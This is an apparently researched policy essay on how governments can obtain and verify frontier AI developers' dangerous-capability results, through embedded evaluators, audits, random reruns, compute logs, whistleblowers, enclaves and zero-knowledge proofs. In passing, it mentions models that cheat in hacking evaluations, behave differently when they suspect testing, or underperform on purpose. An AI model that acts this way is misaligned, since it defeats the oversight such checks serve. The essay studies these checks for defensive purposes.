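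Few other evaluators have such terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they were worried about their trade secrets.

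A resident evaluator can also learn by talking to employees. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who study the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But employees have to believe that talking is safe. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding external assessors. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would leave less room for such disputes.

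### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

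The published reviews partly answer the complaint about ties. In May, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's report, and its October review showed little sign of favouritism. The lack of authority is harder to dispute, since Anthropic can end the arrangement and METR cannot make the company fix anything.

Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that evaluators with an employee's access also have an employee's volume of material to read. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic holds hundreds of millions of transcripts, so six people would need to choose carefully where to look.

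METR (2026) has proposed reviewing a whole company at intervals, instead of one model at each release, to make better use of limited staff. These reviews would also cover models the company never releases.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

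- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

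The accord does not require auditors to report to the government. Their findings go to a committee of the company's board, which decides what happens next. Business Standard reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

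The original text had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
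| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor also assesses only whether the company's controls work, so it could approve them without ever listing the company's evaluation results. If those results included the five bad ones, the board might learn of them while the government did not.

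Auditors who report to a board are still useful, since directors can dismiss managers and stop a launch. The accord would help the government much more if auditors had to send it the same report on the same day.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier developer. They would check that the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei named METR as an example and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea.

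On November 30 Amodei asked Congress to put this arrangement into law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules he proposed. Developers would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. State agencies or licensed private organisations would carry out compulsory tests. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The government could stop training or deployment if safeguards did not keep up with capabilities.

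This would give the government more than the accord does, though how much more depends on the drafting. According to the summary in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a highly critical column, developers would share their most sensitive material with independent evaluators, regulators or both. If sharing with either is enough, a developer could show all of it to a private evaluator without showing the government any.

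Critics call the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. They make two separate complaints. The first is that strict rules protect large companies from small ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only wealthy, established companies could afford to comply. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made a similar argument in August 2026 against an earlier proposal for a federal testing body. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting "pure regulatory capture".

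The other complaint is about the evaluators' connections to AI developers. The American Conservative reports that METR received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. HotAir expects a law to give people with connections like these oversight of the whole industry.

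Anthropic would answer the first complaint by exempting small companies. When Sacks accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy in October 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone, as The Decoder reports in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. California's SB 53 already has such thresholds. Resident evaluators should also create a shorter queue than Sacks feared, because they can do much of their work while the company is still training the model.

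Amodei has also defended Anthropic's motives. In an October reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduced, he listed steps that had helped safety and cost the company money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and he thought the delay had probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months. These sacrifices are some evidence that he means what he says. But a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it, so Congress would have to judge the rules by their likely effects.

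Public funding would help with the complaint about evaluators' ties, which neither thresholds nor sacrifices address. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but wants the money to come from the state or a pooled fund in the long run. If the state also chose the evaluators, a developer could not fill the posts with its friends.

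### Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and Boeing's staff

The United States has decades of experience with officials who work inside the businesses they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead has manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf.

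| | OCC bank examiners | NRC resident inspectors | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | At least two per site under long-standing policy | About 1,500 at the time of the 737 MAX crashes |
| Employer | The OCC | The NRC | Boeing |
| Source of money | Fees on banks | Mostly fees on the nuclear industry | Boeing |
| Access and powers | Can examine all the bank's affairs and question staff under oath; the agency can impose fines and order changes | Immediate access, like a regular employee's; the agency can impose fines and order a shutdown | Can approve designs and test results for the FAA |
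| Rotation | The lead examiner moves on after five years | No more than seven years at one site | No comparable rule |

All three systems have failed badly at least once.

In the London Whale affair of 2012, JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets on corporate debt by traders in its Chief Investment Office. The New York Times reported that regulators had not assigned any of their resident examiners to that office. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left data about the portfolio out of its routine reports, and that its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had failed to investigate when the traders repeatedly exceeded their risk limits. Although the bank had broad obligations to its regulator and dozens of examiners in the building, it kept the problem from them for months.

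The failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was different because the inspectors had seen signs of trouble. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on. The NRC regarded the owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

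Senior officials also gave way. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted the plant shut down by the end of December for an inspection, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency did so largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy.

Boeing's case is the closest to a withheld evaluation result. The 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result and none told the agency. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

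The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who replied perceived undue pressure from the company and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These engineers had all the access a resident evaluator would need, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve such employees individually and barred manufacturers from interfering with their work.

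### Pay, rotation and reporting lines

An AI developer can pay for its own supervision without controlling it. Banks and nuclear plants, for example, pay fees to an agency that hires and assigns their inspectors. If frontier developers paid a similar levy, the amount would not depend on the findings. Under its contract with Accenture, by contrast, Anthropic pays the firm that evaluates it.

Future pay is a harder problem, because frontier developers offer salaries that no government can match, and an evaluator who hopes to join one may avoid annoying it. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they supervised. AI evaluators would probably need a longer wait, some compensation for it so that good candidates still apply, and a rule against owning shares in the companies they inspect.

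Residents can also come to share the outlook of the people they see every day. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners as too deferential, and one person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job. Rotating staff could not prevent capture that happens so quickly. The CIA officers at Gehlen's headquarters faced the same pressure.

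Rotation limits how long such ties can build up, but departing evaluators take their knowledge of the company with them. An evaluator may need months to learn a developer's code, tests and internal vocabulary. Staggered terms reduce the loss. In a team of twelve with three-year terms, four people leave each year and eight remain who know the company. Three years is shorter than the limits for banks or nuclear plants, but frontier AI changes faster than either.

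Rotation would not have helped much at Davis-Besse, where the inspectors did not understand the significance of what they saw and their superiors accepted a delay. To guard against such failures, the agency needs specialists at headquarters who read samples of the raw evidence without having met the company's staff. When senior officials overrule a resident's recommendation, they should have to record why, so that an inspector general or a legislative committee can examine the decision later.

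The London Whale case suggests that resident evaluators should choose their own desks and spend a fixed share of their time on teams that have reported no problems. An agency tends to watch the units it already worries about, and a company has reason to put risky work elsewhere. Nuclear inspection has a useful rule that plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The equivalent for AI would be the right to join any internal channel or open any test log without notifying the team that owns it.

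The Boeing engineers had access but did not report to an independent employer. A resident evaluator who finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold should have to tell the agency within a day, even if the company is already working on the problem. Managers will usually have a plausible reason to wait for more analysis, and the agency can consider that reason once it has the result.

Governments may struggle to find enough qualified people. Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation through its partnership with Accenture, which is twenty times CAISI's annual budget. Until a levy raises more money, an agency could hire organisations such as METR to do the work. It would have to choose them itself, pay them, receive their unredacted findings, and make sure the developer could not remove them.

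## Checking the results without taking the company's word

Officials who get a developer's results, from a report or a resident evaluator, still have to decide whether to believe them. Some checks require only tests that the government runs anyway. Others require the company's computing records, help from its staff, or cryptography that engineers are still developing.

### The government's own tests

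The easiest check is to compare the company's results with the government's. In December 2026, UK AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details, and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the systems that held the fictional company's research. The institute gave no hints and planted no weaknesses for the models to find.

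Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says that UK AISI tested a pre-release version between November 10 and 13. The network had taken five months to build, but officials then needed only four days to get an important result about a new model.

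UK AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards off, so the results don't show whether the public version would refuse to help an attacker. No security staff monitored the network, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' protections. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. A company could cite these conditions to dispute the results, so officials need to keep and share full records of their own tests too.

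The institute treats the result as a minimum, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains. Better tools or a larger budget might have revealed more. If officials find a stronger ability than the company reported, the company has underestimated its model or understated the result, but a weaker finding may only mean that officials tested less well.

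In this case, OpenAI had already given both models its highest hacking rating, "Critical", and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the new evidence supports it. That is a good reason to believe the rating, but the test could not show how many hacking evaluations OpenAI had run, how earlier snapshots had scored, or what the company had found in biology.

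Comparisons also require the same model and the same budget. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier simulated network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, so it probably was better.

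UK AISI found that performance was still rising at the budget limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A company that stopped at 10 million might honestly report a much lower score.

### Rerunning a random sample

Officials cannot repeat all of a developer's tests, but they can check a random sample. Suppose the evaluation register lists all 100 evaluations in the running example, but the company has replaced five of the real results with better ones. Officials choose 20 lines at random, read the transcripts behind them and rerun the tests. They catch the company if their sample includes at least one of the five.

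It is easiest to calculate the chance that they miss all five. The sample leaves 80 lines unopened, and every false line has to be among them. The first has an 80 in 100 chance of being there. If it is, 79 unopened lines remain among the other 99, so the chance for the second is 79 in 99, and so on:

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

Officials therefore miss all five 32% of the time and find at least one 68% of the time.

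| Lines inspected out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one of five false results | Chance of finding a single false result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 30 | 84% | 30% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% |

Repeated checks are much more likely to catch falsified results. If officials checked a random 20 of a company's 100 results each quarter, a company that falsified five every quarter would have only about a 1% chance of going undetected for a year. But a company that hid only its single worst result would usually go undetected in any one quarter, so officials should always inspect the tests for the most dangerous abilities and choose the rest at random.

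All of this fails if the company never entered the five runs in the register. The 95 lines that remain are all true, so even inspecting every one would not reveal a hidden result. The check could even do harm, because officials who see 20 honest results will trust the company more. A company could also leave three runs off the register and falsify the other two, in which case a sample of 20 from the 97 lines would find a falsified result only 37% of the time.

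The company also has to complete its entries before officials choose which 20 lines to open, and it must not be able to predict their choice. Otherwise it could alter just those lines before officials see them.

A rerun will seldom reproduce the original transcript, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that even without this randomness, rounding differs with the way a chip groups its calculations, and one changed word can alter everything after it. Officials therefore have to compare success rates. Suppose a company reports no successes in ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is 30%, there is only a 3% chance of that result, and officials should ask questions. If the true rate is 10%, the chance is 35%, and the company may well be honest.

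When an evaluation is rerun, officials should read the transcripts as well as compare the scores, because a model that cheats in both runs can get the same misleading score twice. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

The two sides also have to agree where to run the tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses rerunning part of a developer's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but says this would be very difficult. With a domestic company, officials could run the tests on the company's own machines. The model would then never leave the building, but officials would have to check that the company had loaded the right version.

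### Matching the register to the computing records

Every evaluation uses computing time, so a run that is missing from the register may still appear in the company's logs. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do, an inspector checks the records, and the operator shows that the unexplained hours are too few for it to have broken the rules.

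Proposals to compare computing totals are mainly meant for treaties that limit large training runs, which take enormous amounts of computing. Evaluations take so little that comparing totals would be useless for finding missing ones. If a company left five evaluations out of its records, and each would take 100 hours on one chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish all five in three minutes, and nobody would notice three minutes missing from a quarter's records.

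Officials would have to compare individual jobs instead. They could list every job that loaded a particular snapshot or opened a file of test questions, then look for the matching line in the register. If 100 test jobs ran and the register has 95 entries, the company has to explain the other five. This check can find runs that random sampling of the register would miss, because it starts from a list that the company's computers create automatically.

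However, the company still controls the logs. An engineer could hide a test by labelling it as debugging or pasting its questions into an ordinary chat with the model. A company can also overlook records by accident, as Anthropic did when its search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts. If a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, officials can compare its logs with the provider's billing records, which the developer cannot edit. Google owns its data centres, so officials would have no such outside record for it.

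### Protecting staff who report omissions

An employee may know about a test that appears in neither the register nor the logs. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work, partly because these methods can cover almost any kind of claim. An official could ask each member of a testing team which evaluations they ran that quarter and compare the answers with the register.

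Suppose ten people know about the five withheld results, and each independently has a one in ten chance of reporting them. The chance that at least one does is 65%, or 19% if only two people know. These figures are only a guide, because real employees influence one another. For example, a well-publicised dismissal could discourage all ten from reporting, or seeing a colleague report could encourage the rest.

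California's SB 53 already prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they need reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach is real. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

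A software engineer who noticed five test jobs missing from the register might not qualify under the Californian law, because assessing risk is not part of the engineer's job. And if the register were voluntary, leaving out a result might not break the law. An access arrangement should therefore let any employee or contractor report a missing result directly to the agency, without having to show that the result is dangerous.

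It should also override confidentiality agreements. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

Tips can be wrong, and some come from people with a grudge. An agency should use a tip to decide which logs to inspect, not as proof that the company cheated.

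### Committing to a result

A company can also use cryptography to show that it has not changed a result. A cryptographic commitment works a little like a sealed envelope:

1. The company adds a long random number to the file of results.
2. It puts the file and the number through a hash function, a public formula that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint.
3. It sends the agency the fingerprint and keeps the file.
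4. When it later hands over the file and the random number, the agency applies the same formula and compares the fingerprints.

If the company had changed a single digit, the fingerprints would not match. The random number keeps the score secret in the meantime. Without it, an official who expected a whole number from 0 to 100 could compute the fingerprint of each of the 101 possibilities until one matched.

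A company can also cover 100 transcripts with one fingerprint. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the company can later reveal chosen parts of the data and prove that they belonged to the original. This suits random sampling, because the company commits to all 100 transcripts before officials choose 20, and the other 80 stay secret.

Commitments take almost no time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a complete record of a model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. But a commitment proves only that the company had that exact file by a certain date. The company might have falsified the file before committing to it, tested the wrong model, or left out some runs.

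### Running a secret test on a secret model

Sometimes a company refuses to hand over its model, while the agency refuses to reveal its questions in case the company trains the model on them. A secure enclave can protect both. It is a sealed-off area of a computer, protected by the chip itself, whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use one:

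1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave with software that both have agreed on.
2. The chip produces a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Both parties check the signature and the fingerprint.
3. The company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted. Each also gets to review the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out and restricted to approved operations.
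4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Google tried this on its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. Its partners included OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this kind of work, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute. One test used questions that had never been given to any model, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another set, about harmful content in a local context. The paper gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works but not that the model is safe. In a smaller trial in 2024, UK AISI and Anthropic used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and five rows of biology data.

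The pilot required more trust than the full procedure should. Google could not run the model entirely on open software, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, which is the chip's evidence of what it was running. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model.

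Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher costs on older hardware. Running a small Llama model in enclaves that could use only ordinary processors cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The prototype produced scores, including 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, and bound each score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Google's pilot avoided most of the extra cost by using a newer graphics chip, but it used only one, and the largest models need many.

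CAISI is studying the same technology. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a research agreement, signed in March 2026, to develop ways of testing AI while keeping models, data or questions confidential. NIST named no developer or model and set no date for results. It said the research would inform voluntary standards, and gave AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of what people might measure. The agreement therefore does not yet provide a routine way to check a developer's dangerous-capability results.

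An enclave can prove that a particular model took a particular test and got a particular score. To show that it was the right model, officials would also have to compare its fingerprint with that of the model the company uses. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that a system for doing this was one to four years away, and were unsure whether existing chips could resist tampering by a government. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a service that runs models in enclaves. It concluded that companies could comply within two or three years with a rule requiring such a service.

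Secure hardware might eventually reveal skipped tests too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using it to prove that a developer ran certain automated evaluations at regular intervals during training, so a skipped evaluation would leave a gap.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets an official confirm that a particular model produced an answer, without seeing the model's weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. It then runs the model on a question, expresses the calculation as an enormous set of equations, and produces a proof that all of them hold. An official with the commitment, question, answer and proof can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

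A short check can cover billions of steps. One common technique, called sumcheck, tests a claim about the total of a very long list of numbers. In each round, the official supplies a random number and the company restates its claim for a list half as long. After 30 rounds, a list of about a billion numbers has shrunk to one, which the official can check directly. If the company lied about the total, its claim about that last number would almost certainly be wrong, because it could not predict the official's random numbers.

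Anthropic released a system of this kind, FlashProve, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it can process about 110 tokens a second on one graphics chip with a 400-billion-weight Llama model. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

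Solberg's system, Sable, handles longer texts and proves a 4,096-token request on a smaller model for 6.4 cents. But its proofs reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model.

These systems cannot yet cover a test like Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would take FlashProve nearly eight days on one chip even if the model were no harder to process than Llama. FlashProve also accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, less than two pages of text, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes.

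FlashProve also proves a slightly different calculation from the one companies normally run. It works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while commercial services use faster, less exact arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every word. An honest company could therefore be unable to prove a reply it had already sent.

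Checking only part of the calculation would take less computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random pieces of it after the model has replied. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the software checks k pieces, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − σ)<sup>k</sup>. With 5% of the work wrong and 20 pieces checked, the chance is 64%, slightly below the 68% in the register example because the same piece can be picked twice. Song's default settings give a strong guarantee only when at least half of the work is wrong, so smaller changes could go undetected.

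A zero-knowledge proof cannot show that the company tried hard to elicit the model's full abilities. The company could prove every step of a biology test even if safeguards made the model refuse most of the questions, or if the model underperformed on purpose. Officials would still need the company's record of its elicitation efforts, or a better test of their own.

The table shows which checks can expose four ways of making a model look safer than it is.

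| Check | False score in the register | Run left out of the register | Wrong model tested | Weak effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own tests | If they reveal more than the company reported | No | Only if officials can verify the version | If officials try harder |
| Random reruns | Often | No | Only if officials can verify the version | If officials change the setup |
| Computing records | If they include scores | Yes, if they are complete | If they identify the version | In part, through time spent |
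| Staff reports | If someone knows and speaks | If someone knows and speaks | If someone knows and speaks | If someone knows and speaks |
| Commitment | Only if the company changes it later | No | No | No |
| Enclave or zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for tests it covers | No | If the fingerprint matches the model in use | No |

### How researchers caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen began selling a new line of diesel cars in the United States in 2008. Their software detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. The laboratory results were therefore accurate but did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road. Repeating the standard laboratory test would not have exposed the problem, and neither would a zero-knowledge proof of the results, even though the proof would have been valid.

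The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, found the gap while trying to show that diesel cars could meet America's strict emissions limits on real roads. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW, drove them around California, and took one of the Volkswagens to Seattle and back.

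The BMW mostly kept within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the California air regulator's laboratory tests.

The team published its findings in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and began a recall that December, but the regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told California's officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company formally admitted this on September 3, about seven years after the first sales and 16 months after the university published its results.

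The road tests revealed a discrepancy that Volkswagen could not explain, but to learn its cause, regulators needed help from inside the company and the power to withhold approval. An AI agency could look for a similar discrepancy by comparing a model's behaviour in evaluations with its behaviour in ordinary work. The comparison matters even if nobody at the company intends to cheat, because models such as Mythos 5.2 sometimes suspect that they are being tested and may act differently.

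The engineers in West Virginia could get the cars without Volkswagen's permission, but nobody outside a developer can get a model it keeps for internal use without the developer's permission. To run the equivalent of a road test, officials would need the right to choose transcripts from the model's everyday work, or to mix test tasks in with its real ones without warning the team that uses it.

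## Limiting what the government may do with the results

Each power to inspect a developer's files gives officials more information they could misuse. A complete evaluation register, for example, lists every test on which a company's model did badly. A developer that doesn't know who will read the register, or what they may do with it, has a reason to keep bad results out of it.

Suppose one of the five bad results in the running example shows that the model can find unknown flaws in a widely used operating system. Spies could steal the result from the agency's computers, and a journalist or competitor could request it under public-records law. A regulator or an injured customer could use it in court. An official could learn how the company tests its models and then take a job with a rival. A security agency could leave the flaws unfixed and use them to break into foreign computers. A politician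 who dislikes the company could use the result as an excuse to cancel its contracts.

| What the developer fears | Protective term | Can the developer enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leak or theft | Hazardous transcripts stay on the developer's computers, and the agency logs every reader | In part; a contract may bring damages, but no court can undo a leak |
| Release under public-records law | A legal exemption, with notice before any release | Yes; a court can block the release |
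| Use in enforcement or lawsuits | A ban on using shared results as evidence | Yes; a judge can exclude them |
| Advantage to rivals | A ban on reuse for a competitor's benefit, and a waiting period before officials join one | In part; compensation is possible if a law promised confidentiality |
| Offensive use by security agencies | A duty to pass flaws to whoever can fix them | Hardly; the developer would seldom learn of a breach |
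| Political retaliation | A ban on penalising disclosure, with the burden of proof on the government | Uncertain; two courts recently disagreed in the closest case |

Limits on how the government may use the results are easiest to enforce when it needs a court to uphold the action that breaks them. For example, a regulator that fines a company on the basis of protected results may have to defend the fine before a judge. The limits are harder to enforce against a security agency that secretly exploits a flaw the results revealed, because it can act without anyone else's cooperation.

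Senior officials can cause leaks through carelessness. CBS News' *Trump nominee to lead nation's cyber agency removed from post* reports that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uploaded documents marked "for official use only" to a public version of ChatGPT. Under the June 2026 executive order, that agency helps design the government's testing of frontier models.

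Criminals or adversaries can also obtain a security agency's secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years without telling Microsoft. The NSA warned the company once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft issued a fix in March. That May, attackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

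### What existing law protects

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most unreleased evaluation results should meet that test if the agency gives the assurance in writing.

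Agencies generally have to warn a company before they release its commercial information, and the company can ask a federal court to stop them. An official who discloses trade secrets without legal authority can also lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. But only the Justice Department can bring that prosecution, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not allow an agency to withhold anything from Congress. California goes further by exempting the incident reports and summaries of internal risk it receives under SB 53 from its public-records law.

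In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court dealt with the fear that data given to the government will help rivals. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides, and a 1978 law let the agency use one company's data when it considered another's application. The court held that Monsanto could be owed compensation for trade secrets it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute guaranteed their confidentiality, but not for data it submitted when the law gave no such guarantee. A developer should therefore get the guarantee into a statute, or at least a signed contract, before it hands over the results.

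Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, a general confidentiality rule, requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. But the Commission both receives a developer's results and imposes the fines, so it can still use those results against the developer.

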